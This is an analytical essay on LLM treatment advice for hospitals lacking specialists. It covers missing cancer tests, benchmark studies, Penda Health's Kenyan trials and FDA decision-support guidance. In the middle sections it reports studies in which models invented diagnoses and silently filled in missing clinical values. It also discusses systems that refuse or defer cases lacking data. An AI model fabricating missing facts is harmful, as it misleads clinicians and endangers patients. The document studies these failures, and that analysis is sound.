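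### Late diagnosis and missing tests

Mongolia is an example of how different the patients can be. In August 2026 a team from Asan Medical Center in Seoul visited a cancer centre in Erdenet, in northern Mongolia. The hospital reported that as many as 71.3% of cancer patients are diagnosed at an advanced stage (Asan Medical Center, 2026). This seems to refer to patients in northern Mongolia, but the hospital gives no year, source or number of patients. National figures are similar. Tsogbadrakh (2026), in *Can routine health information monitor patient-centered palliative care for advanced cancer?*, reports that 74.3% of the 5,711 cancers formally staged in 2021 were at stage III or IV, as were 63.7% of those staged in 2024. *Overview of Cancer Control in Armenia and Policy Implications* gives a share of 49.6% for Armenia in 2019.

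Advanced cancers are often harder to advise on. The software in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) scored highest on stage I cases and lowest on stage III, and Watson's agreement with the Bangkok oncologists was lowest for stage IV cases.

However, a cancer found late can still have a recorded stage. Mongolia's 2021 figures include a stage for every new cancer, although 270 were staged clinically rather than by the standard system. The Erdenet centre provides better evidence of missing tests. A shortage of specialists had made breast biopsies difficult there, and the visitors performed six themselves. The centre has no resident breast surgeon or lung specialist, and patients with suspected cancer travel about eight hours to the capital for specialised tests. Without a biopsy, a hospital has no hormone receptor or HER2 results to enter.

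Results can be missing even where oncologists work. *Factors Related to Advanced Stage of Cancer Presentation in Botswana* covers 214 patients at an oncology clinic in the capital between 2015 and 2017, and the stage was unknown for 36.4% of them. Some may have had a stage that never reached the researchers' records. Hospitals without oncologists could well have larger gaps, since poorer countries tend to be short of both pathologists and oncologists, as *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer Treatment* notes. But this evidence is about countries and single clinics, and a direct comparison of records from hospitals with and without oncologists would support the second premise much more strongly.

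### What software does with a gap in the record

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, removed one kind of information at a time from written cases and asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, for a diagnosis. Its accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and by 16.6 without imaging. Their system, which asks follow-up questions, recovered much of the loss, but it got the hidden results from a simulated patient, and a hospital that never ran the tests would have no results to give.

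Newer models also depend on complete records. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, discovered partway through their work that they had given the models radiology reports at a resolution too low to read. Although the models already had the scans, their scores rose by about 6% on average when the researchers supplied readable reports. In a few trials with an unreadable report and no scan, models sometimes invented a diagnosis.

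A wrong guess is most dangerous when the model doesn't treat it as a guess. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested this with clinical scores, such as one for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two means high risk. If the patient has had a stroke, the answer is "high risk" even when everything else is unknown. If the patient has high blood pressure, no other recorded risk factor and an unknown diabetes status, the total could be one or two, and the only right answer is that nobody can tell yet. In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals the missing items allow, and T the threshold:

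- the answer is settled if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T
- the answer is open if S_min < T ≤ S_max

The researchers gave eight LLMs such cases, using only scores that each model could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. When missing information left the answer open and the prompt asked only for a verdict, the models recognised that the answer was open in 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models made 125 errors. In 102 of these, the model filled in a plausible value for the missing one and continued.

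The same tendency could affect the woman with the breast lump. Most breast cancers are HER2-negative, so software that assumed a negative result would be right for most women but would leave the others without a drug they need.

### Who would notice

An oncologist reading that recommendation would probably ask for the HER2 result, but a general physician may not know that it matters. Watanabe and colleagues warn that non-experts cannot check whether the available information is sufficient, and that a model's correct explanation of a score may make its conclusion seem reliable. So errors caused by missing tests are likely to be among those that a hospital without specialists is least able to catch.

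The broader claim that non-specialists catch fewer errors rests mainly on the X-ray experiment, which compared radiologists with other physicians. The Nigerian and Pakistani studies included no specialists, so they can't support that comparison.

### LLMs on cases from poorer countries

Recent studies of LLMs on African cases seem at first to contradict the argument, because the models usually did better than local clinicians.

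| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bassett and colleagues, South Africa | 300 inpatients at a large teaching hospital, ten LLMs | 10–18% of LLM answers rated a serious safety risk, against 22% of the ward's own diagnoses |
| Mwaniki and colleagues, Kenya | 507 cases written by nurses, five LLMs | LLMs scored 4.29–4.68 out of 5 for limiting possible harm, clinicians 3.16 |
| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | 506 questions from community health workers, five LLMs | The best LLM scored 0.83 points out of 5 above local general practitioners |

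The Kenyan figures come from *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), and the Rwandan ones from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In Rwanda, switching from English to Kinyarwanda lowered the models' scores by only 0.15 points on average, although a fifth model, Meditron, gave unusable answers.

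All three research teams removed cases that were missing important information. Bassett and colleagues excluded patients who lacked an essential test, such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke. The Kenyan clinicians discarded incomplete cases before the comparison began. In Rwanda, nurses rejected 1,534 of 7,143 questions, some because they held too little information for a sound answer. This made sense for comparing models with clinicians, but it left out the kind of case in which the second premise predicts the most errors.

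The comparisons with clinicians also don't test whether a model does worse in a poor hospital than in a rich one. A model could lose accuracy in Kenya and still beat an inexperienced doctor there. More than half of the Kenyan clinicians had under a year's experience, and the clinicians' answers had a median length of 100 words, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models. Raters tend to reward longer answers because they leave out less. In South Africa, three of the ten LLMs tested also did most of the scoring, although the researchers found no sign that they favoured their own answers. When senior doctors re-examined 20 disputed cases, they agreed more with the models than with the original specialists, so some of the answers rated unsafe may have been right.

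Few of these cases involved cancer treatment. Only 28 of the 539 patients in the full South African collection had cancer, and the researchers scored diagnoses rather than drug regimens.

### Errors that come to light late

A low catch rate does further harm when software repeats the same mistake. Suppose the maker corrects a fault as soon as a doctor catches one instance and reports it. If *c* is the catch rate, then on average (1 − *c*)/*c* patients receive the wrong treatment before the fault is caught. That is 0.25 patients at the invented hospital A and four at hospital B, or 16 times as many.

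Reports from hospital A can protect patients at hospital B when the same fault occurs at both. But if a fault appears only when the HER2 result is missing, and hospital A always has that result, its reports won't reveal the fault.

Patients' outcomes might reveal an error that no doctor recognised, but in Mongolia 61% of the cancer deaths in 2021 came within a year of diagnosis, so one more early death would hardly stand out. Tsogbadrakh also looked for 30 indicators of palliative care in the country's public reports and found seven, which included neither of the two on continuity of care. This is only indirect evidence of limited follow-up, because the study concerned palliative care rather than treatment errors and hospitals may keep better records than they publish.

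A clean safety record means little where nobody can recognise errors. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) credits Iyawo Health, a clinical AI platform at 50 Nigerian health centres, with a "100% safety record" over 60,000 patient encounters a day. That averages 1,200 a day per centre, which seems very high. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark, written by researchers at Iyawo, found that six LLMs sorted invented fever cases safely but varied widely in accuracy. Neither that test nor the absence of reported harm can show how many real patients received wrong advice.

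Checking every answer would be expensive. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, expert review would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate paid to reviewers in the study. Reviewing a random sample would cost much less and could still provide an estimate of the error rate.

### Objections

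Small hospitals may refer their difficult cases elsewhere, which weakens the second premise because the patients who remain could be simpler to treat than those at a cancer centre. But staff must first recognise that a case is difficult, and a woman whose cancer has spread unnoticed looks like a simple case. Some patients also can't make an eight-hour journey to another hospital. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the patients a hospital treats on the software's advice with those it refers, looking at their cancer stage, other illnesses and missing tests.

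Treatment for common cancers often follows well-known guidelines. This weakens the first premise and, to some extent, the third, since a general physician can look up a guideline too. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* found that GPT-5.5 agreed with specialists more on guideline-based drug treatment than on surgery. But applying a guideline requires the cancer's stage and markers, and if any of these is wrong, even a simple rule gives the wrong answer. Measuring error rates for each cancer and stage on the records small hospitals actually have would show how far the objection holds.

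A system could also decline cases that lack the necessary information. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) describes a tool that checks proposed cancer treatments and classes stage, previous treatment, biomarkers and the patient's general fitness as critical. Declining would break the link between missing tests and wrong advice, and so weaken the second premise, but it would also lead to unnecessary refusals. When Watanabe and colleagues instructed Llama 4 Maverick to admit uncertainty, the share of open cases it recognised rose from 64% to 86%, but its accuracy on settled cases with missing items fell from 81% to 62%. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) found that letting a model ask for information or defer to a clinician prevented some correct decisions as well as some wrong ones. A system that refused every patient without a stage would have refused over a third of those in the Botswana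 study. A hospital would need to know how many cases the system declines, how often it is wrong about the rest, and what happens to the patients whose cases it declines.

The strongest objection to the first premise is probably that newer models may make fewer errors. The frontier model's results in Hausa support this, although that was only one model. If better software cut the hypothetical error rates from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%, doctors would act on wrong advice for 2 per 1,000 patients at hospital A and 16 at hospital B. Hospital B would be far safer than before, but its rate would still be eight times A's because the catch rates wouldn't have changed. Catch rates might even fall if doctors came to expect no mistakes.

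Hospitals without specialists may not be using the best models, either. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a system for Ugandan clinics that runs offline on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and its developers put ease of deployment ahead of accuracy. Price is less of an obstacle for hospitals with an internet connection. In the South African study, GPT-5 Mini came within 5% of the best model's score for about two cents a case. A fair test would take cancer cases from small hospitals, leave the missing results missing, give the same cases to current frontier models and the models those hospitals use, and have oncologists judge every recommendation.

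## Advice without a specialist compared with care without a specialist

The strongest argument for treatment advice systems in hospitals without specialists is that many patients there would never see a specialist anyway. If the woman with the breast lump can't reach an oncologist, the general physician will decide on her treatment with or without software. The software helps her if it leads the physician to make fewer or less serious mistakes, even if an oncologist would find it too unreliable to use.

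Unaided care often goes wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,469 consultations from 2024 at clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers could ask an LLM for advice. Physicians who reviewed the records had a safety concern with 37% of the officers' notes as they stood before the LLM replied, and considered the possible harm severe or life-threatening in 9% of the notes. The officers chose when to ask for advice, so these cases may have been harder than usual.

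In the Kenyan comparison by Mwaniki and colleagues, one of the widest gaps between the LLMs and the mostly junior doctors was in leaving out critical information. On a scale where higher scores mean fewer omissions, the doctors scored 2.58 out of 5 and the LLMs 4.16 to 4.68. A doctor's answer cost $3.35 in time, and an LLM's cost less than two cents in computing. Better access to clinics would not solve the problem of such omissions. In the report of their later trial, Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

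### When following the advice helps

Suppose a generalist always follows the software. Let *x* be the number of patients whom the generalist alone would treat wrongly and the advice would treat correctly. Let *y* be the number whom the generalist alone would treat correctly and the advice would treat wrongly. Following the advice reduces the number of errors if:

*x* > *y*

Patients whom both would treat correctly, or both wrongly, don't affect the comparison. The condition therefore holds whenever the advice is wrong less often than the generalist. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

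| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist alone right | 710 | 40 | 750 |
| Generalist alone wrong | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Following the advice corrects 190 errors and creates 40, so the total falls from 250 to 100. Sixty patients get a wrong treatment either way, although the software's wrong treatment might be better or worse for them than the generalist's.

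Errors differ in how much harm they do. If *h* is the average harm from an error that the advice corrects and *k* the average harm from one that it creates, the condition becomes:

*x* × *h* > *y* × *k*

In the example, following the advice does more harm than good if the average new error is more than 4.75 times (190/40) as harmful as the average corrected one. Suppose 2% of the corrected errors would have been fatal and 10% of the new ones are. The advice then prevents 3.8 deaths on average and causes 4, even though it removes more than half of all errors.

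Cancer treatment could produce such a difference. Without software, a general physician might give no chemotherapy, whereas the software may recommend toxic drugs that the physician has never managed. But failing to treat a curable cancer can also be fatal, so the more severe harm could equally occur without the software.

The advice helps 190 patients but causes new errors for 40 others, who would have received the right treatment without it. If nobody can predict who those 40 will be, the advice lowers each patient's risk of a wrong treatment from 25% to 10%. Each patient then has a good reason to accept it, provided the new errors aren't much more severe than those it prevents.

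That reason does not apply to a recognisable group of patients for whom the advice does worse than the generalist. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients also have tuberculosis. Among them, the generalist errs in 15 cases and the advice in 40. Among the other 900, the generalist errs in 235 and the advice in 60. Following the advice for everyone leaves 100 errors. Following it only for patients without tuberculosis leaves 75, because it avoids 25 errors among the patients with tuberculosis. The hospital would need local validation to discover that the advice does worse for these patients.

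The argument also assumes that the patient's alternative is the generalist. At UB Songdo, which used Watson without oncologists, some patients could presumably have gone to the national cancer center in the same city. Suppose specialists err in 5% of cases, the generalist in 25% and the advice in 10%. If a share *p* of patients would have reached a specialist without the software, their error rate without it is:

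0.05*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)

This is below 10% when *p* is above 75%. A hospital that used to refer nearly all its patients successfully would therefore make them worse off, on average, by treating them on the software's advice instead. Where patients face a long journey or waiting list, fewer reach a specialist and some arrive too late, so the software is more likely to be the better option.

### Penda Health and the 2025 study

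The largest studies of LLM advice for clinicians without senior support come from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda introduced a tool called AI Consult in February 2024. At first, clinical officers had to press a button to get its advice, as they did in the 1,469 consultations above. In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with software that runs in the background.

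When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, the record system sends GPT-4o the notes and a summary of relevant guidelines. A green tick means the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can choose to read. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still keep the original plan. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose looked like a cold to the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri. She received a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

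*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the software. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the software. The table shows the results for the main study period, from March onwards. The last column is calculated from the published reductions.

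| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate without and with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

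Korom and colleagues estimated that the software would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone, and treatment errors in about 29,000. Even with the software, the raters found a treatment error in about half of visits.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the records and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and another ten worked for Penda. The raters didn't know which records came from clinicians with the software, which limits how far the two organizations' interests could have influenced individual ratings.

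A more serious weakness is that the ratings were based on records. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the software and 490 without it, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors reading records saw more improvement than the physicians who had examined the patients. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the records, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They acknowledge that an LLM may give higher ratings to notes that clinicians have written to satisfy another LLM. The physicians also agreed only modestly with one another about whether a record contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22).

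Patients reported no clear benefit. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the software said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients responded. Patients' reports are also a poor guide to errors. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drug.

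The improvement also depended on management. In the first month, when Penda trained clinicians but didn't press them to act on the alerts, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which is compatible with no effect. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues on the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. That share fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the software.

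That measure rewards clinicians for satisfying the software whether or not the alert is right. The alerts were informative, since the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of visits that ended in green. But they found no treatment error in the other 32% of the red-alert visits. The errors in green visits also mean that an officer who treated the green tick as a specialist's approval would often be mistaken.

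Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One of the patients who died was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician could not see the software's advice. The software was running in the background for comparison and had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician did have the software. It had recommended oxygen, but the clinician may not have seen the alerts, which weren't reliably visible at that stage. Penda's reviewers concluded that the software's advice had not caused harm in any of the 12 cases. In three, it had failed to suggest a safer alternative, including for a woman in early pregnancy who received a drug she should not have taken.

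### The 2026 trial

Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether the software improved patients' health. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to work with the software and 51 without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

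The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six experienced Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

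| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the software (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

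The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Its results make a very large benefit unlikely.

The records improved more clearly than patient outcomes. Among the 2,000 visits that the physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the software, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient. This difference was larger than the LLM's cost of four cents, which excludes the rest of the system.

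### How the raw and adjusted figures can differ

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the software, but the adjusted result favoured the software. Without adjustment, the odds ratio would be about 1.08, the opposite direction from 0.77. This can happen when the two groups have different shares of their patients in clinics where failure is more common, as in this invented example:

| | Failures with the software | Failures without it |
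|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 105 of 3,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 117 of 5,000 (2.3%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

The software does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend clinic A, where failures are more common with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic removes the distortion by comparing patients mainly with others at the same clinic.

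The Kenyan trial was open to this problem because the researchers randomised officers, and some officers saw far more patients at certain clinics than others did. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the software saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so the uneven numbers are a likely but unconfirmed cause. Differences between individual officers could also have contributed.

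The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't prove a benefit. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds, and the number of failures was higher with the software. The researchers report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the software, but these aren't 14 independent confirmations because the model pulls each clinic's result towards the average. Missing patients could also affect the comparison, since the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the software group and 29 in the other, and the two groups differed by only eight failures.

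### Good advice that clinicians ignored

The trial's physicians also examined 1,000 of the LLM's responses that had triggered red alerts. They rated 49.4% of the advice definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the physicians considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

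In these clinics, the unjustified decisions more often involved failing to follow acceptable advice fully than accepting bad advice. Of the 716 unjustified decisions, at most 195 involved an officer who followed the advice fully, and at most 42 involved advice that the physicians considered unsafe or inappropriate. That leaves at least 479 in which an officer did not fully follow acceptable advice.

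The physicians looked only at red alerts, so the 4.2% is not the software's overall error rate. The sample would not have included any mistake that the software missed and marked with a green tick. The result also depends on who judges. When Penda's own quality team checked 100 responses from the 2024 version, it found none unsafe. The outside physicians who reviewed the 1,469 consultations from later that year judged 7.8% of responses potentially harmful.

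The 2024 consultations also show that officers who ignore much of the advice don't necessarily filter out the harmful part. Officers at least partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that harmful advice was much more likely to influence care, but their follow-up suggests a less worrying explanation for part of the gap. Most of the recommendations with major safety concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or drug that was already in the officer's plan. An officer could "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually required a change. The patient still gets the wrong treatment in these cases, but the error was already in the plan and the software failed to correct it.

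The earlier example of 1,000 patients shows how much uptake matters:

| How the generalist uses the advice | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Follows a fifth of it, good or bad | 38 | 8 | 220 |
| Follows 22% of corrections and 58% of harmful changes | 42 | 23 | 231 |
| Follows all of it | 190 | 40 | 100 |
| Follows only the corrections | 190 | 0 | 60 |

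A generalist who follows a fifth of the advice gets only a fifth of the net benefit. Pressing clinicians to follow more of it, as Penda did, would help in this example even if they couldn't tell good advice from bad. But the same pressure would do harm if the software were wrong more often than the generalist, or if its errors were much more severe. *From model failure to system harm* uses the 2024 consultations and the later trial to argue that monitoring should track the software's output, the clinician's use of it and the patient's outcome separately.

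### What the trial cannot show

The trial could have missed rare but severe harm. The reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the software. But when a study of 4,693 patients finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600 (the usual 95% upper limit). At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients a year. This assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every case. Agweyu and colleagues write that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospitalisation or death, and they decided not to extend theirs. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, works for the trial's sponsor, the global health organisation PATH. He told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failure.

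The trial offers little direct evidence about cancer care. About 60% of the patients had feverish or infectious illnesses, only 1.5% were over 55, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency stabilisation or referral. Two weeks is long enough to learn whether an infection has cleared, but a patient who gets the wrong chemotherapy may relapse years later. The software also mostly commented on plans that officers had made for common illnesses, whereas a general physician without cancer training may have no plan to compare with the advice.

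Clinics with less support could see different results. Penda's officers work in an urban private network with laboratories, pharmacies, regular audits and reliable digital records. Penda had also introduced a rule-based system in 2019 and 2020. Together with other improvements, it helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that weaker clinics could benefit more because they have more errors to correct. But they might benefit less, because their officers can't order a recommended test that the clinic doesn't offer and may have nobody to coach them.

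The trial used GPT-4o, and developers have since released much more capable models. Better advice should create fewer new errors, but its benefit would still depend on how often generalists follow it. In the example, even perfect advice would correct only 50 of the 250 errors if the generalist followed a fifth of it, whereas the flawed system achieves a net reduction of 150 when the generalist follows all of its advice. Generalists might trust a newer model more and so follow its advice more often, but the Kenyan results can't show whether they would.

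PATH has also started a smaller trial in Nigeria. GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* describes a toll-free telephone line that gives AI-generated answers to health workers without internet access. The trial is due to run until the workers have logged 3,000 patient encounters, and its results don't appear to be public yet. These workers are probably more like clinicians with nobody to consult than Penda's officers are, but 3,000 encounters would again be too few to detect rare harm.

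AI tools are being deployed faster than they are being tested. According to The Borgen Project, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million investment in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics, starting in Rwanda. The Kenyan trial appeared in print five months later. In February 2026, the Gates Foundation and two other foundations committed $60 million over three years to evaluating health AI in low- and middle-income countries. If the clinics in the first programme introduced the software in a random order and recorded deaths and hospital admissions in the same way, they could provide the large number of patients the Kenyan trial lacked.

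## What medical device and AI law assumes about the person who checks

Device law largely determines whether a developer must test a treatment advice system before hospitals can buy it. The United States exempts some of this software on the ground that a health professional can check its advice. The European Union has no such exemption, but from August 2028 it is due to require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee most AI that counts as a medical device. Both rules depend on a clinician who can recognise bad advice, and a hospital without specialists may not have one.

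### The four criteria in US law

Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and often has to authorise them before sale. In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from these rules in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

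1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

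For the woman with the breast lump, whether software meets the first criterion depends on who reads the tests. Software can meet it by working from the pathologist's report and the radiologist's findings, but not if it analyses the slide or scan itself or takes in a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine. Most systems that work from typed entries meet the second criterion easily. The third excludes advice to patients, and FDA also uses it to exclude software that directs clinicians instead of advising them.

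The fourth criterion, independent review, refers to what the developer intends. Congress did not require anyone to test whether the professionals who use the software can judge the reasons for its advice.

FDA may never apply these criteria to a general-purpose LLM. It regulates products intended for medical use, and a physician who asks an ordinary chatbot to choose a regimen is probably using software that its developer has never presented as a device or as exempt CDS.

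### Whether showing the basis is enough

FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and on which patients, so that users can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data.

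One of FDA's examples, which resembles Watson for Oncology, is software that searches a database of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer. To qualify for the exemption, it gives the user the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on the drug's label. An oncologist could use these to find a fault like the one Taewoo Kang found in Watson's taxane recommendation, where the supporting study had enrolled patients with more advanced disease. A general physician would have the same documents but might not know that this difference mattered.

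FDA partly addresses this problem. In the chemotherapy example, the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. But FDA does not specify how much training is sufficient or how developers should establish that users have it, except to say that some developers may need to do usability tests. It also defines health professionals very broadly, as anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including nurses, dentists, social workers and technologists.

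The developer therefore has considerable freedom to choose the intended user. If the label names oncologists, the software could well qualify for the exemption. If it names all physicians, the developer would have to explain how a physician without cancer training can assess chemotherapy trials, and its claim to the exemption would be much weaker. But a hospital without oncologists can still buy software labeled for them. FDA regulates products and their makers, and mostly lets hospitals and licensing bodies decide which doctors may treat which patients. A developer that advertised to hospitals without oncologists would take a bigger risk, because FDA can infer a product's intended use from how a company promotes it.

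Some kinds of disclosure would help even a generalist. Under FDA's approach, the developer of a system like Watson should disclose that the advice came from its trainers' preferences and not from the studies on the screen. A physician can understand that without knowing oncology. A notice that the HER2 result is missing would also help, because the physician could then order the test before starting treatment.

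### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

FDA's interpretation of the criteria has changed several times. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the September 2022 guidance exempted much less software than the 2019 draft would have. FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. Martin Makary, then the Commissioner, said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

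| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3, so the software is a device | Still fails criterion 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A treatment plan for a specific patient | Fails criterion 3 | FDA gives an example, for cognitive impairment, in which it would not enforce the rules |
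| Time-critical advice | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4, and some examples still cite both |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under criterion 3, as more likely when software gives a single answer | Discussed under criterion 4, without the remark about single answers |
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

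The promise not to enforce the rules is called enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, so FDA could withdraw its discretion later. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* instead describes such software as potentially exempt. The difference may not matter to a developer today, but software that a hospital buys could become a regulated device in a few years without any change in the law.

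FDA still regulates time-critical advice because a clinician who has to act at once can't examine the reasons for it. The agency hasn't defined "time-critical", but one of its examples treats predicting heart trouble within the next 24 hours as a device function, while it may not enforce its requirements for a general prediction of future risk.

FDA moved automation bias to the fourth criterion. In principle it belongs there, because a user who can't assess the reasons for advice is more likely to rely on the advice itself. Some lawyers misread this change. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), for example, describes FDA as walking back the factor. FDA still doesn't discuss how the user's training affects automation bias.

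FDA issued the January revisions without first asking for public comment, using its "Level 2" procedure for existing practices and minor changes of interpretation. Gonzalez and Newberger call skipping this step unusual because the changes are more than minor. People can comment at any time, but Covington, a law firm, notes that FDA may not act on comments until it next revises the document. Publishing a draft first would have let hospitals and patients' groups ask what "sufficient training" means before the policy took effect.

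### Both versions applied to a cancer system

Suppose an American hospital without an oncologist uses software to choose chemotherapy for the woman with the breast lump. FDA has not published a decision on this exact case, so the table below is an interpretation of the two versions. It assumes nothing else about the software would make it a device.

| Software | Under the 2022 guidance | Under the 2026 guidance |
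|---|---|---|
| Reads her scan or biopsy slide | Device | Device |
| Names one regimen when several would be appropriate | Device | Device |
| Names one regimen when only one is appropriate | Device | FDA would probably not enforce the rules if the software meets criterion 4 |
| Ranks several regimens, labelled for oncologists | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
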